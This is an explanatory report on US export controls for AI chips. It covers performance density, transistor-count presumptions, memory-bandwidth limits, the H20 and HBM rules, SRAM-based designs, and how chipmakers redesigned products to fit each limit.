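This research matters less for a limit on individual chips, because DiLoCo only saves traffic between groups of chips. The chips inside a group still split one copy of the model among them and need fast links to train it. A chip rule could set its limit low enough to disrupt that training, but the chips would then also be poor at running large models, which was not what BIS tried to do in 2022. The research matters more for a limit on the links between groups, because low-communication methods already work at about the speed of a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection. Such a connection carries 0.0125 gigabytes per second, tens of thousands of times less than the 2022 limit. Epoch AI expects that training projects on the open internet will stay behind the leading companies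 this decade, but mainly because they can't gather enough chips. In December 2025, the largest runs by these projects had used about a thousandth of the computation behind the biggest models.

### Confining chips to small groups

Some researchers still see link limits as one of the more promising tools for an international agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest dividing a known data centre's chips into pods of perhaps 128, so that countries could check that it isn't carrying out a forbidden training run. Links within a pod would be fast, but links to the outside would be so slow that they could carry the text a model reads and writes but not the corrections that chips exchange in training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar fixed pod and a more flexible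 version with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on their total bandwidth.

This is nearly the reverse of the H800, whose links were slow inside the server and fast outside it. It also depends on inspectors seeing how the data centre is wired, whereas an export rule has to work from the chip alone, but the inspectors would not need to see any of the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

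The idea works because text takes up little space. Suppose each chip in a pod writes 2,000 tokens per second, a generous figure for a model like V3. At four bytes per token, the whole pod sends out about one megabyte per second. If the same pod helped train V3 by ordinary data parallelism, it would have to send 671 billion corrections every 20 seconds. In 16-bit numbers that is 67 gigabytes per second, about 65,000 times as much. A regulator can therefore choose from a wide range of limits that would let the pod send out answers but not corrections.

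Low-communication training uses up most of that range. For example, if the regulator sets a limit that slows ordinary data parallelism 100-fold, a developer who synchronises every 500 steps sends 500 times less data and is hardly slowed. The regulator could tighten the limit, since the corrections would still need about 130 times as much bandwidth as the text. Sending them as 4-bit numbers would reduce that to about 30 times. Compression like Covenant-72B's would remove almost all of the remaining difference if it worked just as well with such rare synchronisation. It probably would not, because each saving reduces quality somewhat, but the regulator's margin depends on research that is still advancing.

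Averaging would still make the developer's training less efficient. V3's 2,048 chips would make 16 pods, and Epoch AI's figures imply that the same result would take about 1.7 times as much computation. A cluster of 100,000 chips would make about 780 pods and need nearly four times as much. These are long extrapolations, but Rahman's simulations gave a similar result, in which training over ordinary internet connections cost about three times as much as training in one place. Tripling the cost would be a real obstacle, and the extra chips would give inspectors more to find, but a determined government could afford it.

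The pod's memory may be a firmer limit than its links, because in DiLoCo each pod has to hold a full copy of the model. V3's 8.7 terabytes would just fit into the 10.2 terabytes of 128 H100s, with little left for intermediate results. A larger model would have to span several pods, so the traffic between its layers would also cross the slow links. Pluralis Research, another start-up, has compressed that traffic up to 100-fold, but for a model of only 8 billion parameters. Replacing the H100s with H200s would raise the pod's memory to 18 terabytes without adding chips, so a pod rule should limit total memory as well as the number of chips. Rahman recommends memory thresholds for unregistered clusters for much the same reason.

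Pods also leave a growing part of AI development unrestricted. After the initial training, developers improve a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the best attempts. Most of the computation goes into writing the attempts, which is the kind of work pods permit. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way, collecting attempts from more than 800 separate groups of chips and using four times as much computation to write them as to update the model. The groups need updated parameters from time to time but can work with a version several steps out of date. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on initial training and accept that an agreement may eventually have to cover later stages too.

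## What does performance density add, and how can a chip stay under it?

When BIS dropped its limit on links in October 2023, it still had to deal with customers who could buy more chips. Four chips, each with a TPP just below 4,800, have a higher combined TPP than an H100, and without a limit on links, their maker could have connected them at full speed. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, quote BIS as wanting to prevent "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

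Simply lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 would have covered the old chips and gaming chips that, in CSET's view, officials wanted to leave alone. One was Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017 with a TPP of 2,000. BIS needed a way to tell a new chip rated 2,000 from an old one, and the easiest difference to measure is size. The V100's die covers about 815 square millimetres, while a chip with the H100's density would need about 103 square millimetres for the same TPP.

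### Which silicon counts

The formula is short:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of all the chip's logic dies made with non-planar transistors. Logic dies carry processing circuits rather than bulk memory. A non-planar transistor usually carries current through a thin upright fin instead of flat along the silicon's surface. Factories typically use non-planar transistors in processes labelled 16 nanometres or below. By this formula, the A100 has a performance density of 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04, and the H100 has 19.4.

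A BIS official said in a November 2023 briefing, summarised by CSET, that exporters should count the whole of each such die, including the caches, which are small, fast memories that keep data close to the arithmetic units. High-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor does not count.

Because the applicable area excludes planar dies, a designer can't lower the density by packing cheap, older silicon next to a modern processor. Adding a planar die that does arithmetic raises the density, because TPP includes every processing unit on the chip while the area includes only the non-planar dies. The definition gives no value for a chip made entirely with planar transistors, because its applicable area is zero. BIS presumably meant only the 4,800 limit to apply to such chips.

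The exclusion also applies only to planar silicon. A 12-nanometre process has fins, so it isn't planar, and it costs far less per square millimetre than the newest processes. A designer could therefore put the memory controllers and connections on a large 12-nanometre die, and the die's whole area would count by the rule's wording.

### The limits

3A090.a covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. 3A090.b covers a middle band below those thresholds. This table shows which licence a data-centre chip needs for export to China.

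| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | None | None | None | None |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | None | None | Expedited (b) | Full (a) |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | None | Expedited (b) | Expedited (b) | Full (a) |
| 4,800 or more | Full (a) | Full (a) | Full (a) | Full (a) |

BIS usually denied full licences for exports to China until January 2026, when it relaxed its policy for some chips. An exporter seeking an expedited licence applies at least 25 days before shipping. Goujon and Kleinhans call the middle band a grey zone because a company designing a chip for it has to allow for BIS changing the limits after seeing how the industry responds.

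The density limit of 5.92 is 2% below the A100's figure, so the A100 again seems to have been the model. Goujon and Kleinhans list values for several other chips, which show how the control depends on both TPP and density. The V100, with a density of 2.45, needs no licence under 3A090. Nvidia's L40, with a TPP of 2,896 and a density of 4.76, falls in the middle band. Google's TPU v4 has a TPP of only 4,400, but its density of 7.81 puts it under the full control. AMD's MI250 has a much lower density, 3.76, but is still under the full control because its TPP is 5,792.

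These rules apply only to chips "designed or marketed" for data centres. Any other chip is exempt from both controls below a TPP of 4,800, whatever its density, and needs only the expedited licence above that. So a chip with a TPP of 4,700 on a 400-square-millimetre die, a density of nearly 12, is exempt as a gaming card but needs a full licence as a data-centre product. CSET expects officials to classify chips by looking at the maker's advertising and at features such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections. BIS evidently found the distinction hard to define, because it asked the public how to make it more precise.

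The October 2023 rule also covered more buyers. The 2022 controls on chips had applied to China and Macau, and BIS added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. The rule also required a licence for sales anywhere to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, so that a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by ordering H100s through a German subsidiary.

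### Staying under the limits

A designer who wants to escape the density limits can add silicon. Dividing the TPP by the density limit gives the area needed.

| TPP of the chip | Die area needed to avoid 3A090.a | Die area needed to avoid both controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,599 | Any | Any |
| 2,399 | More than 405 mm² | More than 750 mm² |
| 4,799 | More than 811 mm² | More than 3,000 mm² |

A 750-square-millimetre die is large but ordinary, and somewhat smaller than the H100's. An area of 3,000 square millimetres would take nearly four dies of the H100's size in one package. Hardly anyone would build that, because two chips rated 2,399 provide the same TPP with half the silicon. The seller would have to keep the two chips on separate boards, though, if CSET is right that exporters should add up everything on a circuit board. On one board, they would have a combined TPP of 4,798 and a density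 of about 3.2, which would put the pair in the middle band.

If a designer can match the H100's density, the circuits for a TPP of 2,399 would take about 123 square millimetres, and the other 627 would serve only to lower the chip's performance density. By a standard estimate, a 300-millimetre wafer would give about a seventh as many padded chips as unpadded ones. Replacing one H100 would take 6.6 padded chips and about 4,900 square millimetres of silicon, six times the H100's area.

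Large dies are also more likely to have manufacturing defects. Goujon and Kleinhans illustrate this with a wafer that has 20 random defects. If the wafer holds 600 dies of a small Apple phone processor, 580 of them (97%) work, compared with only 46 of 66 (70%) if the dies are the size of the A100's. A padded die would avoid much of this loss, since a chip still works if the defect is in blank silicon. Silicon is also only part of the price of an AI chip, which needs high-bandwidth memory and complex packaging too.

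The designer can also use the extra area to improve the chip. Caches count towards the area, and a bigger cache means fewer trips to memory, which many AI programs spend their time waiting for. The designer could instead build twice as many arithmetic units and run them at half the speed. The TPP stays the same and the density falls by up to half. The chip should also use less energy per operation, because slower circuits can usually run at a lower voltage. Since both options give the buyer some benefit from the extra silicon, the density limit is more certain to raise a chip's cost than to make the chip worse.

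The quickest method is to take an existing large die and disable most of it. This lowers the TPP but not the area, because BIS counts the whole die. An H100 die cut down to a TPP of 4,799 has a density of 5.90, just low enough to move it from the full control into the middle band. At a TPP of 2,399, about 15% of its original rating, its density is 2.95 and it avoids both the full control and the middle band. Nvidia made its H20 for China in a similar way. This method takes little design work, and the maker can use some dies whose defects fall in the disabled parts. But a chip sold in large numbers will also need good dies, each of which could have been a full H100.

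None of this is necessary for a chip with a TPP below 1,600, because the rule sets no density limit there. Ten chips rated 1,599 have slightly more total TPP than one H100, and at the H100's density they would need about the same total area of silicon. The buyer would instead pay for ten packages, ten sets of memory and, on CSET's reading, ten separate boards. Making many small chips work together is also a serious nuisance when training a large model. The density measure doesn't add to that difficulty, so the workaround that BIS described is still open to anyone willing to use chips this small.

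### What density stands for

CSET calls density a proxy for how advanced a chip is. A better manufacturing process fits more transistors into each square millimetre, and smaller transistors generally take less energy to switch. A buyer who uses many weaker chips to make up for lacking stronger ones therefore needs more power. Eight V100s roughly match one H100 in TPP, but at Nvidia's rated power they draw 2,400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. The density limits do not restrict the V100 because anyone who builds a large cluster from chips like it will pay more than three times as much for electricity, as well as paying for extra buildings and networking.

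However, performance density is only loosely linked to energy efficiency. From the V100 to the H100, density rose about eightfold while TPP per watt rose only 3.4-fold. Raising a chip's clock speed can even increase density while lowering efficiency, because each operation usually takes more energy.

Performance density is also only partly a measure of manufacturing. The A100 has about 54 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion on a slightly smaller die, so transistors per square millimetre rose by about half, while performance density more than tripled. The rest of the gain came from higher clock speeds and design changes, including larger tensor cores. Google's TPU v4 has a higher performance density than the A100, although both are made on 7-nanometre processes.

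The proxy fails worst for cut-down chips. An H100 die reduced to a TPP of 2,399 has nearly the same density as a V100, so the rule treats it as old technology, even though its transistors are two process generations newer and the circuits left running keep most of their efficiency. In 2023, BIS wanted to separate new chips from old ones, and density does that well when nobody has altered the chips to pass the test.

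### What a chip factory can see

Performance density is also hard for foundries to check, because they rely on their customers to tell them the TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in January 2025 that contracts can forbid foundries from analysing a customer's design file, and that working out performance from the file is difficult in any case. It therefore put more weight on the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows immediately, and the number of transistors, which the foundry can confirm with the packaging company.

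BIS had already used transistor count in its 2023 warning sign for products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. That threshold was just low enough to cover the A100, but it was a poor guide to newer designs. The H100 has a TPP of about 200 per billion transistors, so a similar chip with 49 billion would have a TPP of about 9,700, twice the TPP limit, without triggering the warning. BIS also worried that a customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors from a foundry, then pay a separate packaging company to combine them into one powerful product.

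In January 2025, BIS reversed the burden of proof by telling manufacturers to presume that advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres. The presumption covers any logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, including many harmless products. Apple's M3 Max, for example, is a laptop processor with 92 billion transistors, more than the H100. Manufacturers can overcome the presumption if an approved or authorised designer attests that the chip falls outside 3A090.a, or if the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

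The original list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. Authorised designers are companies from Taiwan and friendly countries that let the foundry report on them every quarter to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Since April 2026 they must also have applied for approval, and their status lapses 180 days after the application. The transistor count must come from one of 24 approved packaging companies, or from the foundry if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. The count covers the whole package because the packager knows how many dies went in. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, BIS set higher ceilings of 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The 2025 text omits a figure for 2028, apparently by mistake. Another paragraph reverses the test by telling factories to presume the worst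 about chips *below* the ceiling, while the explanation published in January says "exceeding".

A limit of 30 billion transistors is a much better filter than 50 billion, but it doesn't match the performance limits. At the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip with 30 billion transistors could have a TPP of about 5,900. That chip would still legally need a licence, but the foundry would again depend on the customer to tell it so. The quick way of estimating the count narrows this gap, because it assumes that the designer packed in as many transistors as the process allows, and real designs have far fewer. But BIS also lets foundries count the transistors in the design file for borderline cases. The gap will also widen if designers keep getting more TPP from each transistor, as Nvidia did between the A100 and the H100, when the ratio doubled.

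The 2025 rule let a designer in China or elsewhere use the transistor count if a qualifying company did the packaging. BIS changed that on November 19, 2026. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the foundry's and packager's attestations no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in an affected country. These are the countries that already faced chip controls, including China and Russia, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers can overcome the presumption only if they are approved or authorised.

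According to 이, the change targets Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that split a design to keep each chip under the ceiling and then have the chips made in South Korea or Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security says more generally that it wants oversight of companies from certain countries that seek advanced production in third countries. A lower ceiling would not have solved this, because a front company can split a design into smaller pieces.

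The drawback is that a low transistor count no longer protects harmless chips made by designers from these countries. The companies relying on that protection were reportedly mainly small and medium-sized designers without approved status. A Malaysian company with a modest 12-nanometre chip now has to win BIS's approval or have its foundry apply for a licence. Chinese designers are worse off, because the 2025 rule made companies headquartered in China ineligible for approval. Unless BIS has lifted that bar, a foreign foundry must presume that even a Chinese phone processor with a few billion transistors is a data-centre AI chip.

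## Why did memory bandwidth become a regulated quantity?

TPP and performance density both measure a chip's arithmetic capacity. Nvidia kept its H20 outside 3A090 by removing most of that capacity, which left a TPP of 2,368, but it gave the chip more and faster memory than the H100 has. According to Somala's *Ban the H20*, the H20 has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and reads it at 4.0 terabytes per second. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads it at about 3.35 terabytes per second. The H20's reduced arithmetic capacity is a severe handicap in training but much less of one in inference, which means running an already trained model.

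### Prefill and decode

A language model responds to a prompt in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together, fetching each parameter from memory once and using it for thousands of tokens. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, so their speed usually determines how long prefill takes.

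In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip fetches the parameters again and performs only one multiply-accumulate with each. It also reads the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to recalculate them. The arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. Somala reports that GPUs typically use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30% to 50% in training.

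Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits a program's speed. They calculate how long the arithmetic would take at peak speed and how long the memory traffic would take at peak bandwidth. The two can overlap, so the whole job takes at least as long as the slower one, and any spare capacity in the other goes unused.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it from memory to write one token. The H100 can do that about 48 times per second and the H20 about 57 times, so one user can receive at most that many tokens per second. The H100 can do the 140 billion operations needed for each token in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

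A chip can serve many users with the same memory traffic through batching, which uses each parameter for every user's next token before fetching another. Each added user requires more arithmetic, though, and the H20 can perform only 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough for about 2,100 tokens per second. It reaches that limit with 37 users, while the H100 can perform enough arithmetic for 295 users.

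| 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 48 | 57 |
| Users served before arithmetic runs out | 295 | 37 |
| Most tokens per second for all users together | 14,100 | 2,100 |
| Shortest time to read a 10,000-token prompt | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

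These figures ignore the key-value cache and assume that both chips reach their theoretical peaks.

### Is the H20 better than the H100 at inference?

In 2025 IFP, an American think tank, urged the government to stop H20 sales to China, partly because the H20 was "20% faster than the H100" at inference. The difference in the example is almost the same, since 57 is 19% more than 48. But that is the speed for a single user. Somala also gives a figure of 20%, but only for low batch sizes, meaning few users at a time. Above about 44 users, the H100 writes more tokens in total, and it reads prompts nearly seven times as fast at any number of users. A company selling access to a model wants large batches because they make each token cheaper, so the H100 is clearly the better chip for much commercial work.

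The key-value cache changes this comparison when conversations are long. Users share the model's parameters but not the cache, so batching doesn't reduce the traffic the cache causes. Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 0.16 megabytes for each token of context if the cache also uses 8-bit numbers. Suppose a server with eight chips runs this model and fills the rest of its memory with 4,096-token conversations. By the roofline method, an H100 server can write about 35,000 tokens per second and an H20 server about 16,000. With 32,768-token conversations, both servers spend most of their time reading caches, and the H20 server is about 20% ahead again, at 5,400 tokens per second against 4,400.

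Most conversations are short. *SHIP*, by Bitar, Vayalapra and colleagues, reports that on the cloud service of the American chip company Groq, 92% of requests to a reasoning model and 97% of those to an ordinary model used fewer than about 8,200 tokens. But some ran to 100,000 tokens, and long requests take up a much larger share of a chip's time than of total requests.

The H20's advantage also depends on model design, and it is smallest with the kind of model that made Chinese developers famous. DeepSeek's models compress the key-value cache by more than 90%, according to Somala, which leaves much less data to read. By Bitar and colleagues' count, DeepSeek-V3 performs 128 operations for each byte of cache it reads, while Llama 3.3 70B performs 8. At 16-bit precision, the H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, but the H20 can perform only 37, so its arithmetic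 speed would limit it when running DeepSeek-V3.

Buyers can also avoid the H20's main weakness by dividing the work. Bitar and colleagues note that some services run prefill and decode on separate chips. A Chinese company with a stock of older H800s could use them to process prompts and use H20s to generate the answers.

IFP's claim is therefore right about the speed of a single answer and often right about very long contexts, but wrong about inference in general. It still exposed a gap in the rules. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, and none of the rules' processor measures showed that it could match or beat the H100 at anything.

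### Why inference came to matter for capability

BIS designed its first chip controls mainly around training. At the time, developers made models more capable by training larger ones on more data, and used inference to serve the finished product to customers. Reasoning models changed that by writing a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Up to a point, their answers improve as the chain gets longer. According to Nvidia, which sells the chips, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called this another scaling law in early 2025 and said that more computing for "long thinking" makes the answer smarter. Bitar and colleagues reported in 2026 that reasoning models write two to ten times as many tokens as other models for the same prompt.

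Those tokens come from decode, and the model has to write a single chain of reasoning in order. Adding users to the batch doesn't speed it up. In the example above, a chain of 20,000 tokens would take at least seven minutes on one H100 and just under six on one H20. Agents, which do tasks by repeatedly calling other software and reading the results, have the same problem at every step.

Inference has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage used for INTELLECT-2, most of the computation can go to generating attempts at problems. Somala describes a further loop in which developers train a better base model on examples written by reasoning models, then turn it into a better reasoning model. Somala also expects AI systems that do AI research to need a lot of inference, since a developer with more inference capacity can run more of them at once.

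This is a strong case for regulating inference chips, but a weaker one for singling out memory bandwidth. Nobody is waiting for an answer during reinforcement learning, so the developer can run hundreds of attempts in one batch. A chip with little arithmetic capacity then falls behind unless the attempts are long. Bandwidth matters most when an answer has to come quickly or the context is very long, and both are often true for reasoning models and agents.

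Delay may also weaken a restriction more when it covers inference chips. Somala estimates that a GPU one generation old can deliver 60% to 70% of the current generation's inference performance, because memory bandwidth improves slowly. Chips that a buyer stockpiles before a restriction therefore stay useful longer for inference than for training.

### Memory sold without a processor

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first regulated memory bandwidth in December 2024, when it targeted chips that Chinese companies design for themselves. These companies need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with their processors. BIS described HBM as providing the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models and supercomputing need. HBM is fast mainly because it has so many connections. The five HBM stacks in an H100 have 5,120 data wires in all, each carrying about 5.2 billion bits per second,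 for a total of 3.35 terabytes per second.

The new entry, 3A090.c, covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The exporter divides the memory's bandwidth by the area of its stack or package. One of the H100's stacks supplies 670 gigabytes per second from little more than 100 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6. Ordinary graphics memory has a density below 1, so the limit is well clear of both kinds of memory and covers few harmless products. Dividing by area also makes sense because there is little room beside a processor, so a designer can't make up for slow memory by adding many more stacks.

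IFP reports that the plan to control HBM leaked nearly six months before BIS adopted it, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth. But the control still matters two years later. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese memory maker yet produces HBM in volume, although Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

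3A090.c exempts memory in the same package as a processor. Without that exemption, the entry would have covered nearly every data-centre AI chip, whatever its TPP. The exemption allowed Nvidia to sell China H20s, each containing 96 gigabytes of HBM that would have needed a licence if sold there separately. *Tom's Hardware's AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* (2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that smugglers have used the exemption to move HBM into China.

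IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that would need a licence on its own, which would let it reuse an existing definition. Alternatively, BIS could add memory bandwidth to TPP and performance density as a measure of the whole chip. IFP preferred the second option, a number that BIS could update easily. A number also distinguishes a chip with one stack of HBM from a chip with eight, which a ban on packaged HBM would not.

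### The April 2025 letters

BIS then regulated the bandwidth of whole chips, but by private letter. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies with headquarters there. Nvidia's securities filing says the requirement also covers any other circuit "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", but gives no numbers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments, according to its quarterly results (2025).

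The only published thresholds come from press reports about a different company. According to *Asia Business Daily's NVIDIA and AMD Followed by Intel... US Expands Export Controls on China* (2025), which cites the Financial Times, Intel told Chinese customers by email that a chip would need a licence if it exceeded any of three limits:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second of total DRAM bandwidth
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input and output bandwidth
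- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two combined

These numbers do not fit Nvidia's description very well. To match the H20, a chip needs a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times Intel's figure. Nvidia may have summarised its letter loosely, or the companies may have received different terms. Without an official text, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell. This is a serious weakness of regulating by letter, because a chip designer who hasn't received one can't look up the limit. A letter also binds only the company that receives it.

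If Intel's figures are right, the test was much harder to avoid than the two-part test of 2022, because lowering one number was not enough. The combined limit also keeps a chip from coming close to both separate limits. A chip with 1,350 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1,000 of link bandwidth stays below each separate limit but exceeds the combined one by 650. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a chip at the memory limit could generate at most 20 tokens per second for one user, about a third of the H20's speed.

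The official reason for the letter, according to Nvidia's filing, was concern that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China, not concern about inference. US rules already prohibited sending even weaker chips to China for use in a supercomputer above a certain size, and IFP had argued that the H20 orders broke those rules. IFP estimated that Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s and, to stay within the law, would have had to spread them over some 500 data centres with fewer than about 2,700 chips each. So the government used bandwidth to identify the chips, but based its legal case on how many of them a buyer might connect.

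### The January 2026 test

In January 2026 BIS limited the memory bandwidth of whole chips in a published regulation for the first time, and it did so to relax its policy. Exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

To qualify, a chip must have both a TPP below 21,000 and a DRAM bandwidth below 6,500. The regulation uses "and" every time it states these limits, and the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) also reads it that way. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* mistakenly describes the test as "or". If meeting either limit were enough, a chip made for prefill could qualify with five times the H200's arithmetic performance and cheap graphics memory, and a chip made for decode could qualify with the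 H20's arithmetic performance and twice the H200's memory bandwidth. Since prefill and decode can run on separate chips, a buyer could then combine the two into a system better than anything the policy was meant to allow.

McGuire calculates that the policy permits chips 13 times as powerful as before, which matches 21,000 divided by 1,600, the lowest TPP at which 3A090 can apply. Memory bandwidth increased far less. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which Nvidia could sell freely until April 2025, but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. In the example, the H200 raises a single user's speed from 57 tokens per second to 69. The new policy therefore helps Chinese developers most with training, prefill and large batches. Still, in nine months BIS had raised the acceptable memory bandwidth to more than four times the limit in Intel's email.

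The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined data rate between the chip and all its dynamic random-access memory. The total includes both high-bandwidth memory inside the package and graphics memory outside it, so a designer can't lower it by moving memory off the package. BIS defines interconnect bandwidth much as it defined the transfer rate in 2022, but leaves out connections to other chips in the same package.

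Some memory traffic could count as either DRAM or interconnect bandwidth, because a chip can reach DRAM elsewhere in the system through its links. BIS lets the exporter leave this traffic out of total DRAM bandwidth if it appears in the interconnect figure. That avoids counting it twice, but the January test sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth. A designer could therefore keep local memory bandwidth just below 6,500 gigabytes per second and connect more memory through a fast link. The exporter has to declare the link's speed, so an official could refuse the licence, but the numerical test would not require a refusal.

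BIS also tried to prevent companies from designing new chips around the limits. According to its summary of the rule, the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The amended regulation omits this condition, but it ties exports of each product to the amount sold to American customers, which leaves no allowance for a chip made only for China.

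### What the laboratory checks

The exporter has to declare a chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, packaged memory capacity and peak power, and explain any change in these figures since launch. An independent laboratory then confirms each figure except peak power, which BIS does not expressly require it to check. The laboratory chooses the sample itself. It may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale beyond its testing fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China because the relaxed policy covers only exports from there.

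The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calls the rule's safeguards, including the testing, "almost entirely unenforceable". That seems too harsh for the laboratory checks, because the performance figures describe hardware that is in an American laboratory. The exporter's other promises concern things like which companies will use a Chinese data centre remotely, and McGuire is right that the government has few ways to prove those false.

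Memory bandwidth is also easier to test than TPP, because a simple program that reads through the memory can come fairly close to the theoretical peak. But the laboratory has to confirm that the chip is no faster than declared, and a slow result could mean that the chipmaker has merely limited the memory's speed in firmware. A careful laboratory would therefore also count the active memory stacks and check their rated speed.

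BIS's newest control, the November 2026 rule on remote access, uses only a data centre's aggregate TPP and does not include the bandwidth test. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers the processors in 3A090 but not separately sold HBM. Since the H20 is outside 3A090, a data centre that uses only H20s would not appear to need a licence under the rule, however much memory bandwidth it has.

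### Memory on the processor die

BIS's definition of total DRAM bandwidth also omits static random-access memory (SRAM), and the January rule never mentions it. SRAM sits on the processor die, next to the arithmetic units. It is much faster than DRAM but takes up far more space per bit, so most chips have only enough for a cache.

Groq designed its chips to work without HBM. Each chip holds about 0.23 gigabytes of SRAM, roughly 1/350 of the H100's memory, and Groq spreads a model over hundreds or thousands of them. Bitar and colleagues describe a typical system that runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters, on 576 chips. The system's SRAM has a combined bandwidth of 10,616 terabytes per second, or 18.4 terabytes per second per chip, which is 5.5 times the H100's memory bandwidth and nearly three times the January limit.

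Under BIS's definition, the total DRAM bandwidth of a Groq chip is zero. The system's host computers have DRAM that stores contexts for later use, but the chips reach it over PCIe, so its traffic counts as interconnect bandwidth. All of that DRAM together is only about as fast as the SRAM on one chip.

A limit on link bandwidth would not catch the Groq chip either, because its connections carry 235 gigabytes per second per chip, compared with 1,800 for Nvidia's B200. Groq's connections work well because their delay is short. Data takes 0.3 microseconds to pass from one Groq chip to the next, while Bitar and colleagues put the usual delay between GPUs at 1 to 10 microseconds. This delay matters more than bandwidth when a chip sends many small messages, as it does in decode, and no US chip rule measures it. The Groq chip would apparently have stayed within all three limits in Intel's email.

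The approach works commercially. Groq's cloud served hundreds of billions of tokens per day, and in a month of data from late 2025 it completed requests faster on average than the next two fastest providers of the same models. But it takes a lot of silicon. The parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model would fill more than 300 of these chips, whereas they fit on one H100. Groq's service also becomes less efficient when contexts are long and most of the work is generating answers, because it runs out of space for key-value caches. Bitar and colleagues, who now work at Nvidia, say later generations will have more SRAM and the next one is already in full production.

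TPP still provides some protection. Groq advertised 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second for this chip, a TPP of 6,000, so exports to China need a full licence under 3A090. But because of the SRAM gap, the chip would easily pass both parts of the January test, and its exporter could ask for case-by-case review. A designer could also avoid 3A090 entirely by building an SRAM chip that performs fewer operations per second, and the low performance density of such a large die would help.

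BIS could not close the gap just by adding SRAM to the bandwidth total, because every modern processor has SRAM caches, and their combined bandwidth is enormous even in products that nobody wants to control. SRAM capacity would be a better measure, since SRAM can replace HBM only if it can hold a useful share of the model. Even then, BIS would have to set the limit above the cache capacity of ordinary server processors, some of which already have more SRAM than Groq's chip.

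## How have chipmakers changed their products to fit each limit?

Chipmakers have responded to each US limit with altered versions of existing chips, usually within a few months. Nvidia has made most of them, but AMD, Intel and Biren, a Shanghai start-up that relied on a foreign foundry, have done the same. They usually reduced whatever BIS had just limited and kept as much of the rest as they could.

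The table lists the main versions and the limit that determined each design. Bandwidths are in gigabytes per second, and link bandwidth includes PCIe. A dash means there is no reliable public figure.

| Chip | Appeared | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren BR100 (revised) | Autumn 2022 | 16,384 | 15.3 | 1,640 | 576 | Links: 600 |
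| Nvidia A800 | November 2022 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 464 | Links: 600 |
| Nvidia H800 | March 2023 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 528 | Links: 600 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 for China | July 2023 | 6,920 | – | 2,450 | 589 | Links: 600 |
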